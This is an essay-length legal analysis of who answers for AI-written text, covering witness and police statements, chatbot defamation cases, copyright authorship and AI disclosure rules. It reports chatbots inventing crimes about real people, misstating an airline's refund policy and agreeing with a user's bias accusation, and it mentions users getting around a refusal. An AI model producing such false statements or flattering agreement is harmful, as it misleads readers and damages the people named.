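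The ban on rephrasing would cover even the witness who dictates everything and asks a model to tidy the grammar. Although that may seem excessive, especially for people who write English with difficulty, small changes can matter a great deal in evidence. If a witness types "I think the van was red" and the model returns "The van was red", the edit removes a doubt the other side would want to ask about. The witness may approve the second version simply because it reads better.

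In England, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, reached a less restrictive position. Its working group consulted in February 2026 and published a final report in October. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), witnesses of fact would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. The group wanted evidence to be in the witness's own words. The Council's consultation paper, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), would have required no declaration for transcription or spell-checking. Experts could use AI for substance, but would have to disclose that use in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence.

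The council did not recommend a general declaration for lawyers' arguments, and it rejected a general duty to name the tools they had used, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The distinction is sensible because a judge can assess an argument whoever composed it, and a named lawyer is already responsible for it, whereas a witness's account depends on what that witness knows. The word "influenced" will be hard to apply, though, because a witness may not notice that a fluent draft has changed their meaning. The recommendations are not yet rules, and the committee that writes the civil procedure rules would have to turn them into a practice direction. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge has already given an instruction in line with the council's proposal.

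A rule about written statements also doesn't cover how a witness prepares to testify in court. In *R v FGD* (2026), a prosecution witness had used AI to generate challenging questions about their account, and suggested answers. According to Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses may amount to …*, the court held that this can amount to prohibited witness coaching. It still overturned an order that had halted the prosecution. A test of who typed the evidence would not have caught this problem, because the witness would have spoken every word in court.

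### Police reports and the missing first draft

Police officers are often the only witnesses to describe the events in their reports, and prosecutors use the reports to decide whom to charge. Draft One, a product from the body-camera company Axon, writes much of the narrative in these reports. It transcribes the audio from the officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft with bracketed gaps for details that the officer must supply. The officer fills the gaps, edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and copies it into the department's records.

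The model works from the camera's audio, not its video, so a suspect's nervous look or a hand moving towards a pocket will be absent from the report unless somebody mentioned it aloud. The microphone also picks up unrelated sounds. Police in Heber City, Utah, found an AI-written report that said an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Any officer would catch that error, but it is much easier to approve one that sounds like ordinary police work.

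The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon designed Draft One not to keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had said that storing it would create more disclosure headaches for police and prosecutors. The final report and the camera footage would remain, but without the draft nobody could see what the officer had changed.

Suppose a final report contains the sentence "the driver reached towards his waistband", but the camera was pointing the wrong way to show this. A defence lawyer with the recording and the first draft could narrow down where the sentence came from.

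| Said on the recording? | In the first draft? | Where the sentence probably came from |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The recording, through the model |
| Yes | No | The officer, from memory or from replaying the recording |
| No | Yes | The model, and the officer let it stand |
| No | No | The officer, who remembered it or made it up |

Without the first draft, the lawyer cannot tell whether the model invented a sentence or the officer added it from memory, since either kind of sentence would be in the final report but not on the recording. Asking the officer in court is of limited help, because an honest officer who has read the draft several times may sincerely remember the movement even if the model invented it. Experiments on writing with AI give some reason to worry about this. A saved first draft would show whether the movement was in the text before the officer edited it, though it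 would not prove that the officer saw it.

California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police to state in a report if any of it was written with AI and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage the tool drew on. Under the law, the draft is not the officer's own statement. That is fair, because the officer has not yet adopted it, but the defence can still use the draft to question how the final version was produced.

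Some officers have given an ordinary chatbot even less to work from. In November 2025, Judge Sara Ellis wrote a 233-page opinion on federal immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists in Chicago. *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’* (Lauer, 2025) describes body-camera video of an agent giving ChatGPT a short description and several images and asking for a report narrative. Ellis wrote in a footnote, quoted by Above the Law, that such use "further undermines their credibility and may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

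In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, Judge Ellis (2025) had strong reasons to call the agents' reports inaccurate. One agent claimed that a crowd was "becoming increasingly hostile", but video showed people simply standing there when agents first used force. Other reports described a cyclist throwing a bicycle at agents, but the video showed agents throwing a protester's bicycle aside. However, Ellis wrote only that ChatGPT "may" explain the inaccuracy, and neither example shows that a model wrote the false part. Phrases such as "increasingly hostile" are common in police prose, so a model might well produce one from a one-line prompt, but so might an agent who wanted to justify firing pepper balls. Someone would need the prompt and the output for that report to determine which explanation is right.

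The case ended without a final ruling on the agents' conduct. The plaintiffs' suit was dismissed without prejudice. Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court threw out Ellis's injunction on March 5, 2026, calling it "overbroad" and "constitutionally suspect". The footnote has no binding force, but it is a clear example of a judge treating the way someone wrote a report as a reason to doubt it.

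### Victims and offenders at sentencing

After a conviction, judges often receive statements from the victim about the harm and from the offender about remorse. They look to these statements partly for facts and partly for what they reveal about the person. A model can write text that seems revealing in this way without any information about the victim or the offender.

An English police officer used Microsoft Copilot to draft a victim's statement in *R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, explain that the officer gave Copilot a transcript of the victim's interview and asked for "the most tear-jerking" statement possible that would also meet the guideline for a higher level of harm. The court called this "deplorable" and said that nobody should ever rely on a statement prepared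 in this way in a criminal case. The prompt was excellent evidence of what the officer wanted, but it was no evidence of how much the victim had suffered.

The sentence still stood, because the sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and used only two facts from it: the attacker had worn a balaclava, and the victim had feared that he would kill her. She had said both in the interview. The judges could therefore use the interview transcript to separate her evidence from the model's additions, which is not possible with a police report whose first draft is missing. Police officers have long written statements for victims and read them back, as Dolan and Hill point out, and there is nothing wrong with that if the contents are the victim's own account and the victim adopts them.

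In the best-known American case, a person wrote the words that an AI-generated face and voice delivered. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey dead in a road-rage incident in Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of him told the court it was made with AI, then addressed Horcasitas and spoke of forgiveness. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the script from what she thought he would have said, although she was not ready to forgive Horcasitas herself. Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video and that the forgiveness felt genuine. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than the prosecution had requested, and the defence appealed soon afterwards.

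Nobody in the courtroom mistook the video for a recording, so it was not deceptive in the ordinary sense. But there was no speaker whose forgiveness the judge could assess, because Pelkey had never adopted the words and Wales did not share the feeling they expressed. The video was evidence of what Wales believed about her brother's character. She could have given that evidence in her own voice, with less risk that the judge would respond to the likeness as if Pelkey had spoken.

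Judges have been more sceptical of polished letters submitted in support of offenders. In *DPP v Khan* (2024), Justice David Mossop of the Australian Capital Territory gave little weight to a character reference from the offender's brother, because its wording suggested that a language model had helped to write it. The letter described knowing the offender "personally and professionally", an unusual phrase to use about a brother. In New Zealand, Judge Tom Gilbert received apology letters from a woman he was sentencing for arson and other offences. He asked two AI tools to draft a letter to a judge expressing remorse, and the results were very similar to hers. He gave her a smaller sentence reduction for remorse than her lawyer had sought.

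Gilbert's test was a good way to show that the letter contained little particular to her, but it could not show that she felt no remorse. People who write their own apologies also use stock phrases, and someone who is ashamed and writes badly has an understandable reason to ask for help. As with the shop's letter, the prompt would be more informative than the finished text. An offender who typed a page about what the victim had lost and asked the model only to correct the English has given the judge something to weigh, even if the result sounds like everyone else's letter.

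## Cases about whether the AI company or the business is the speaker

A letter can also harm someone who neither wrote nor received it. Suppose the model had explained the late delivery by falsely stating that the shop's courier "lost its licence last month for stealing parcels". The courier might sue the owner, who asked for the letter and sent it, or the provider, whose model wrote the sentence. If a chatbot on the shop's website had written this to customers, and nobody at the shop read its replies, the courier could sue the shop as deployer.

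Defamation law can hold more than one of them liable. The courier would first have to show publication, meaning that someone communicated a false and damaging statement about the courier to a third party. The owner did that by sending the letter. The provider arguably did it earlier by showing the draft to the owner, who is also a third party. The courier would then have to show fault, which in the US usually means at least negligence if the courier is a private person or business. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In other kinds of claim, courts look more at who controlled the system and chose to offer its answers to the public.

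### Businesses that answer the public with a chatbot

The best-known early case about a business that deployed a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022, after a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to its reply, Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference between the two fares.

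The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Eleven years earlier, Nickel had imagined an airline making a similar excuse for its ticketing system. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had to take reasonable care over everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of it against another. He awarded about C$800. The decision binds no other court, but it is hard to see how the airline could have won, since a chatbot has no money and cannot owe a customer anything.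 Some systems may eventually have a legal status of their own. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Delaware officials proposed a structure in July that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously.

A German court applied similar reasoning to a provider in 2025. xAI's chatbot Grok answers users publicly from its own account on the social network X. That August, it gave a user a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with a note that much of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money, and xAI offered the court no evidence that it did. In a preliminary injunction, LG Hamburg (2025) ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim. The judges held that xAI was responsible for the posts because it operated the account, and that it had in any case adopted them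 as its own by presenting them on that account.

This kind of adoption is easier to prove than adoption under the American evidence rules, because nobody at xAI needed to have read the post. The Hamburg court could require less partly because German law allows an injunction against a false statement without proof of fault, so it did not matter what xAI knew. xAI both made the model and ran the account, so the ruling leaves open whether xAI or the shop would be the speaker if a shop put Grok on its own website. Rivers did not have to decide between two companies either, because Moffatt had claimed only against the airline.

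### Section 230 and generated text

An American AI provider might try to avoid the question by relying on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under this law, no court may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". This is why people generally cannot sue a search engine for linking to a libellous page. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

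Browning argues in *Libel by Chatbot?* (2026) that AI companies themselves fall within this definition. Courts have refused protection to services that contribute materially to whatever makes the content unlawful, and a model makes such a contribution when it produces an accusation from source text containing none. The law professor Eugene Volokh also says in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that section 230 offers no protection for generated text. In the Delaware case described below, Google asked the court to dismiss the suit on three other grounds, which suggests that it had little confidence in the section 230 defence. In *Bouck*, a case about advertising, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that this was an early ruling on unproven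 allegations and that no other court has to follow it.

The words "in whole or in part" allow both the user and the provider to be responsible for a text. If the owner had typed the accusation against the courier and asked only for better grammar, the provider could reasonably argue that the information came from another person. It can't argue this about the one-line request, because the accusation came from the model. Section 230 depends on who composed the accusation, so the result is the same for the edited, skimmed and unread letters.

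### Would a reader have taken it as fact?

OpenAI won the first American defamation case about a chatbot to be decided on the evidence. In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the output falsely said the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of defrauding and embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit. OpenAI initially argued that a chatbot's output is not publication. The judge let the case continue without explaining why, so that argument remains unresolved.

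In May 2025, a Georgia court gave OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output as stating facts. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) recounts that Riehl had received "flat-out fictional responses" from the model before, had accepted terms warning of incorrect output, and had seen replies saying that the model could not provide what he wanted. Walters also admitted that the output had done him no damage, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). These facts were very unfavorable to Walters, so OpenAI's victory is limited evidence of how other cases will go.

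Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a much stronger claim. It says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceiving customers. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River's complaint describes a customer who raised the claims in March 2025 and then cancelled a $150,000 contract, even though the chief executive had explained that they were false. The company estimates its total losses at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that Wolf River appears not to be a public figure, which would spare it from proving actual malice. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline to move it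 to federal court. No court has yet ruled on whether the overviews were defamatory.

A federal judge in Chicago has explained why a search differs from Riehl's session with ChatGPT. James Keene, a former FBI informant whose memoir became the television series *Black Bird*, says that relatives and friends searched for his net worth and read in Google's AI Overviews that he was serving life for murdering three women. The overviews cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim. Google argued that a disclaimer accompanies every overview and that users could have checked the link. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin rejected these arguments as grounds for dismissing the case early. He reasoned that someone who searches for a person's net worth wants a fact, and that a citation makes an overview look like a summary of its source. His reasoning is persuasive because most readers trust a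 link to Wikipedia without opening it. Keene still has to prove his case, and Google may yet show that a disclaimer was visible.

### Whose knowledge counts

The fault requirement is harder to apply, because actual malice concerns what the speaker knew. The model may have no knowledge in the relevant sense, and usually nobody at the provider knew about a particular sentence before a user saw it. In the Georgia case, Walters argued that OpenAI knew its model could hallucinate and marketed it as a research tool anyway. The court found no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that this output was probably false. Goldman adds in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court refused to make a provider liable for every hallucination, and implied that taking steps to reduce them rules out malice. Knowing that some answers will be wrong does seem too little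 to show malice, since newspapers also know that some of their stories will contain mistakes.

Courts therefore look for people at the company who knew the statements were false. *Starbuck v. Google* is the fullest discussion of this requirement so far. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued over 22 outputs that Google's AI produced between August and October 2025, including false claims that he had sexually assaulted women and shot a man in the leg. He had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he took part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and that case settled in August 2025, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the Google suit. Because both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure, he will have to prove actual malice. Adams (2026),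 in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, explains that when the defendant is an organisation, this state of mind must be "brought home" to the people in it who were responsible for the publication.

Starbuck's best evidence is that he had warned Google. He complained publicly in 2023 and exchanged emails with a Google employee. He also wrote to its legal department two weeks before the first of the 22 outputs, and again two days before. Judge Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which false claims they identified. Google objected that its lawyers are not responsible for what its models produce. Adams was unwilling to assume that at this stage, because building and running such a system is a team effort. Otherwise, a company could avoid ever having a guilty mind by sending complaints to a department with no power over the model.

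A warning about one sentence may not prove much about a different sentence the model generates later. This will matter to Keene, whom the court treats as a limited public figure. He complained to Google three times in 2025 and says it apologised privately. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists the outputs he added to his complaint in October. One, from June 2026, repeated almost word for word a year-old claim about a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. Others called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a former "drug-dealing kingpin". The repeated claim is much better evidence of recklessness, because Google knew about it and had time to act. For the new ones, Keene needs to argue more broadly that once a company learns its model keeps inventing crimes for a particular person, it should stop the model from summarising that person's life.

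Starbuck also relies on what the chatbot wrote about itself. One output put the number of users who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917, and another described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constant lying. Adams let both outputs count for now, because Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable at this stage. They should count for very little at trial. Models often make up precise figures, and a user who keeps accusing a chatbot of bias can often get it to agree. Google's server records and internal emails would be far better evidence of how many people saw the claims and whether anyone intended them.

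### The argument that the user asked for it

Providers' strongest argument is that users get these outputs by asking for them, after the provider has warned that they may be wrong. Google's spokesperson said of Starbuck's suit that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading". If a plaintiff coaxed an accusation out of a chatbot and nobody else saw it, it was not published to a third party. Even if others saw it, a prompt such as "list the crimes that this man has been accused of" supplies part of the falsehood. The prompts behind Starbuck's 22 outputs will therefore be important evidence. But this argument does not help much against Keene, whose friends reportedly typed "Jimmy Keene net worth".

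A Munich court considered a more suggestive query in May 2026. A publishing house complained about an AI Overview that appeared when someone searched for its name together with "Betrugsmasche", the German for a fraud scheme. The overview began with "Ja" ("yes") and described subscription traps and unjustified bills. According to the publisher, the model had mixed in reports about unrelated companies. LG München I (2026) treated the overview as Google's own content, so Google could not use the protection that European law gives to hosts and search engines. The searcher in a sense raised the subject of fraud by asking about it, but only the overview asserted that the publisher was dishonest.

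Google told the Munich court that people know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the judges replied that the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. A general warning doesn't identify which answers are false, so someone checking a publisher's reputation can't tell whether to discount this one. The replies that Riehl received were more useful because they concerned the document he had asked about. Google also had a practical way to correct the error, as later overviews warned searchers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. Foo (2026) reports in *Google to challenge German ruling* that the company will appeal.

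The same Munich court had already rejected an attempt to shift responsibility to users in a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs when users asked for them. OpenAI argued that users make the output because they prompt the model. In November 2025, the court held OpenAI responsible because the prompts were simple, while OpenAI had chosen the training data, built the model and run it, and the model largely determined what appeared. The result could differ if a user pastes in half a song or works hard to get around a refusal. Warnings about errors could not have helped OpenAI, because GEMA's complaint was that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics accurately. The court dismissed a claim about altered lyrics that ChatGPT had wrongly attributed to the songwriters. The judgment was open to appeal.

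OpenAI makes a related argument in its October 2026 motion to dismiss three suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, described in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The company says that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. The first point is strong, since the gunman is responsible for the shooting and accurate information about weapons is available in any library. The second matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took care.

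But in these suits the provider could be at fault without being the speaker of anything false. If a customer describes a plan to kill people and a shopkeeper then sells that customer ammunition, the shopkeeper may be liable for the sale despite not having planned the killing. Whether that comparison fits a chatbot depends on the chat log. OpenAI would have had little reason to expect violence from one factual question about a gun, but far more if the messages named a place and a time.

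## Authorship credit and disclosure rules

If a rival shop copied the apology letter word for word for its own customers, the owner probably could not claim the letter as the shop's property in the United States, despite having to answer for every sentence in it. Copyright belongs to authors, and judges and officials decide whether someone is an author by looking at whether that person determined the expression, meaning the particular words or images in the work. Sending the letter and standing behind it do not make the owner its author.

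### Prompts as instructions

American courts have so far decided only the easiest case, in which no human is named as an author. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture made by his program, the Creativity Machine, listing the program as the sole author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025). Judge Millett reasoned that other parts of the Copyright Act don't fit a machine, which has no life, signature or intentions. A copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an owner transfers it by signature, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. She added that no single one of these features is essential, since married women in the nineteenth century wrote books whose copyrights the law forbade them to own. The Act also treats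 an employer as the author of work its staff prepare, but on her reading a human must still have created that work.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Thaler had told the Office that the machine worked autonomously. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but too late for the court to consider the argument. The ruling therefore does not cover people who, like the shop owner, write a prompt and claim the result as their own.

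The Copyright Office addressed those people in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), a report that followed more than 10,000 public comments. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn’t Constitute Authorship* (2025) quotes its main finding: "given current generally available technology, prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control". The Office's reasoning depends on an old distinction between an idea, which anyone may use, and its expression, which an author can own. A prompt usually conveys an idea, and the model then produces one of many possible expressions of it.

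The Office tested this by asking an image generator for a picture of a cat. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report*, the picture included what the prompt had specified, but the prompt hadn't specified the cat's breed, colouring, pose or expression, or asked for the human hand that appeared in the picture. For text, the Office gives the example of a user who requests a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user has chosen a subject and a style, which is more than the shop owner's one-line request specified, but the model still chooses the rhymes, the structure and every word.

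A person can still own part of a text that a model helped to write. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) mentions cases where a person's own work remains perceptible in the output, which describes the dictated letter well. According to the Office's guidance, quoted in Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025), people can also gain rights by selecting and arranging AI material creatively or by changing it enough. The owner who rewrote the greeting and the closing could claim only those lines, which are probably too short and ordinary to protect. The owners who skimmed the letter or never read it could claim nothing. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) points out that a prompt can have copyright if it is creative enough, so someone who types a long and inventive prompt may own it without owning the output.

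### Allen's 624 prompts

The strongest challenge to the Office's position comes from the artist Jason Allen, who made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* in 2022 with the image generator Midjourney. He entered at least 624 prompts before he had a picture he liked, then altered it in Photoshop, and it won a state art competition. The Office was willing to register his own changes if he disclaimed the rest, but Allen wanted to register the whole picture and sued in September 2024.

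In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers compare Allen to a collector who commissions a painting and sends back several attempts before accepting one. They argue that someone who controlled the result would not have needed 624 prompts. They also describe twelve pictures that Midjourney made from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which all show a green, owl-shaped pitcher but differ in shape, eyes and shade of green. Allen kept his prompts secret, saying that revealing them would be like explaining a magic trick. This hurts his case, because nobody can compare his prompts with the final image.

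One heading in the government's brief reads "Mr. Allen Cannot Adopt Expression He Did Not Author". Copyright differs most clearly from the law of evidence on this point. Adopting the model's words can make them evidence against the shop, but it gives the owner no copyright in them. So a ruling that the owner did not author the letter would not help the shop when the customer sues.

Critics of the American position, including Mei, reply that repeatedly prompting and selecting is authorship. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), Allen argues that the Office has a double standard, because photographers own pictures in which luck played a large part and don't have to show precise control over every detail. The government answers that a photographer chooses the pose, the light and the background, and owns the picture to the extent that it reflects those choices.

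The critics are right that selecting can be creative, but how much a selection determines depends on what the person selects from. Choosing one finished picture out of 624 takes about as much information as answering nine yes-or-no questions, since log₂ 624 ≈ 9.3. A writer who chooses among five versions of each sentence in a twenty-sentence letter is picking one of 5²⁰ possible letters, or about 95 trillion. Copyright has no threshold in bits, and a careless person could make all twenty choices at random. Still, the letter writer has a much better claim to have determined the expression than the person who picked the picture, even if the model proposed every sentence.

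The government's argument may also be weaker for a conversation with a chatbot than for Allen's picture. The government says there is no sign that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one, so each time he could only accept the whole image or try again. A chatbot normally takes earlier drafts and instructions into account. If a user tells it to cut the second paragraph and then to move the refund to the top, it makes the second change to the shortened draft. The government notes in its brief that the case does not concern newer systems that let people edit images step by step in plain English.

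In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that a man named Li was the author of an image of a young woman that he had generated with Stable Diffusion. The court found that his choice of prompts and settings and his adjustments to the result reflected his own aesthetic judgment. A blogger had used the image without permission to illustrate a poem, and the court ordered the blogger to apologise and pay 500 yuan. The Beijing judges treated repeated adjustment as evidence of creative work, while American officials treat it as evidence that the user lacked control. Both inferences are reasonable, because someone who keeps adjusting has a standard for the output but has not yet found a way to make the model meet it.

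The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in Allen's case by the third quarter of 2026, but the case is still pending. In May 2026, Ankit Sahni's company brought a related suit in California. Sahni had fed his own photograph of a sunset into an AI tool and asked for the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. According to IP & Media Law Updates, his facts are stronger than Allen's because the photograph is his and remains visible in the result. That puts him closer to the owner who dictated the letter. Both men argue that the Office acted arbitrarily, so either might win only a more careful review of his application.

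### Owning nothing and answering for everything

A person can therefore be responsible for a whole text without owning any of it. This can happen even within copyright law. Wührl and colleagues warn that users may plagiarise existing sources without knowing it, because the model doesn't indicate when a passage came from someone else. In the United States, publishing a copied passage can infringe copyright even if the person who published it didn't know it was copied. So someone who publishes a story written by a model could owe a novelist damages for two copied paragraphs and own no rights in the rest of the story.

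Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues described a wider version of this problem in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023). They argue that people who use a language model may not deserve full credit for good text it produces, but can deserve blame for bad text if they were careless or meant harm. This is coherent because we give credit for skill and effort, and a one-line prompt takes little of either, while carelessness deserves blame even when no skill was involved. Someone who serves guests a shop-bought cake gets no praise for baking it, but is to blame if they left it in the sun all afternoon.

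There is also a practical reason for the asymmetry. Copyright stops everyone else from copying a text, so the public loses something whenever the law grants it. Responsibility for a false letter burdens only the sender, who could have prevented the harm. It makes sense to require more of a person who wants to restrict others than of a person who has to put right their own mistake.

But the arrangement can be unfair to someone who uses a model with skill. If a researcher spends a week directing a model, rejecting its arguments and checking its references, readers may credit the AI for a good article but will blame the researcher for a bad one. Likewise, the shop owner's choice of which damaging lines to delete may be evidence in court, but the Copyright Office would be unlikely to treat it as authorship.

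The public seems to share the intuition behind the asymmetry. In a later experiment, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked about 1,800 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge users of AI. Participants generally gave a person more credit for useful text if the model had been trained on that person's earlier writing. Such training made little difference to blame for harmful text, with a partial exception in China. The experiment measured people's opinions, which cannot settle what is fair.

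Users should remain open to blame despite the unfairness. The better remedy is to credit them for the work they do, such as checking, selecting and directing. That requires some record of the work, which most disclosure rules don't include.

### What institutions ask for

Academic journals agree that a model cannot be an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, explained in 2023 that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for the submitted work. Because the rule is about who is responsible for an article, an author's name on the paper does not show who chose its words. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, requires authors to take responsibility for the work and to have made a substantial intellectual contribution to it. A researcher who takes full responsibility for a paper that a model conceived and wrote would meet only the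 first requirement.

The rules differ more in what authors must disclose. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) compares them and finds most too coarse to be useful. The publisher Elsevier allows AI in preparing manuscripts if authors supervise it, verify the result and disclose the use. Guidance from the engineering society IEEE goes further and requires authors to identify the system, the sections that contain AI-generated content and the level of use. Brazil's national research council, the CNPq, has required researchers since March 2026 to declare the tool and its purpose at any stage of a project. It also forbids them to present AI-generated content as human writing. Resnik and Hosseini, whom Xexéo cites, would require disclosure only where the use was intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work. This would spare authors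 from reporting minor corrections, but it would also let them decide which uses are significant, even when they have a reason to hide them.

STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but requires a video in which one of them explains the work. Unlike a declaration, the video is good evidence that the speaker understands the paper by then. It does not show who found the proof, because a diligent person can study a model's proof until they can explain it well. Evidence of understanding may still be enough for a conference whose reviewers need someone to question. The same test would have caught the mistake in the apology letter, because the owner would have had to explain how the shop knew about the defect and would have realized they couldn't.

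Some open-source software projects record responsibility and AI help separately. Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The project bars AI agents from adding this line, because only a person can make that certification, and asks contributors to name any AI tool they used in a separate "Assisted-by" line. Together, the lines show who took responsibility for the code and whether that person reported using AI. Because contributors add the AI tag themselves, its absence is only weak evidence that no AI was involved. The tag also does not identify which parts the model wrote.

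Websites that depend on volunteers worry more about the work of checking. In December 2022 the programming forum Stack Overflow banned answers from ChatGPT because people could post them in seconds and many looked right but were wrong. In August 2025 English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators immediately delete a page with clear signs that a model wrote it and nobody reviewed it. These signs include sentences addressed to the person who typed the prompt and references to sources that do not exist. The rule works only in obvious cases, because a page will pass if someone removes the telltale sentences without checking any facts.

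### The European labelling duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers that publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose when AI generated or altered it. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The duty does not cover the shop's letter, because the letter is private correspondence. It might cover a notice on the shop's website warning the public about a dangerous part.

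The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but not this duty. Article 50 also requires providers to mark their models' output in a form that software can detect. The amendment gave providers with systems already on the market until late 2026 to do so.

The exception for edited text lets publishers avoid disclosing who composed an article by taking responsibility for it. This suits readers who mainly want someone to complain to, but is less helpful to those who want to know how the article was written. A newspaper may print a model's draft without a label once an editor has reviewed it, so a reader who sees no label cannot tell whether a journalist wrote the piece, an editor approved a model's text, or the publisher broke the law. The scope of the exception also depends on what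 counts as review. If a glance were enough, publishers could omit the label from articles their editors had barely read.

The EU has added a voluntary Code of Practice on how to mark and label AI content. Under a December 2025 draft, publishers relying on the exception would have kept a record of who reviewed the text and when. The record would be useful in a later dispute over whether anyone had read the text.

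Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's output with a hidden statistical signal that software can look for. Cable, who works on AI at the University of Kent, notes in *AI-generated content, trust and authorship* that the company planned to mark more than the Code requires, including some categories the Code exempts. Cable objects that even a reliable watermark shows only that AI was involved, and people may take it to mean that AI was the author. A writer who developed an argument without AI and then had a model correct the English could lose readers' trust for no good reason.

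### Disclosure in more than one dimension

As an alternative to a label, Cable's own post lists the ten steps that produced it. She wrote the first draft in a notebook, had ChatGPT transcribe photographs of the pages, corrected the transcription and approved each suggested edit. She also asked the model to criticise her logic, and had a colleague read the result. Readers learn far more from this list than from "written with AI", but few people will write such a list for every post and even fewer will read it.

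Xexéo proposes a compact code that describes each text along several dimensions, which he calls facets. Three of them form the core:

- Form, from F0 to F4, measures how far someone or something transformed an existing version, from no change to reorganising the whole argument.
- Generation, from G0 to G5, describes how the text came about. G0 is fully human writing, G2 is output from a simple prompt, and G4 is the product of a long conversation.
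- Evaluation, from E0 to E4, describes the checking, from none to independent validation.

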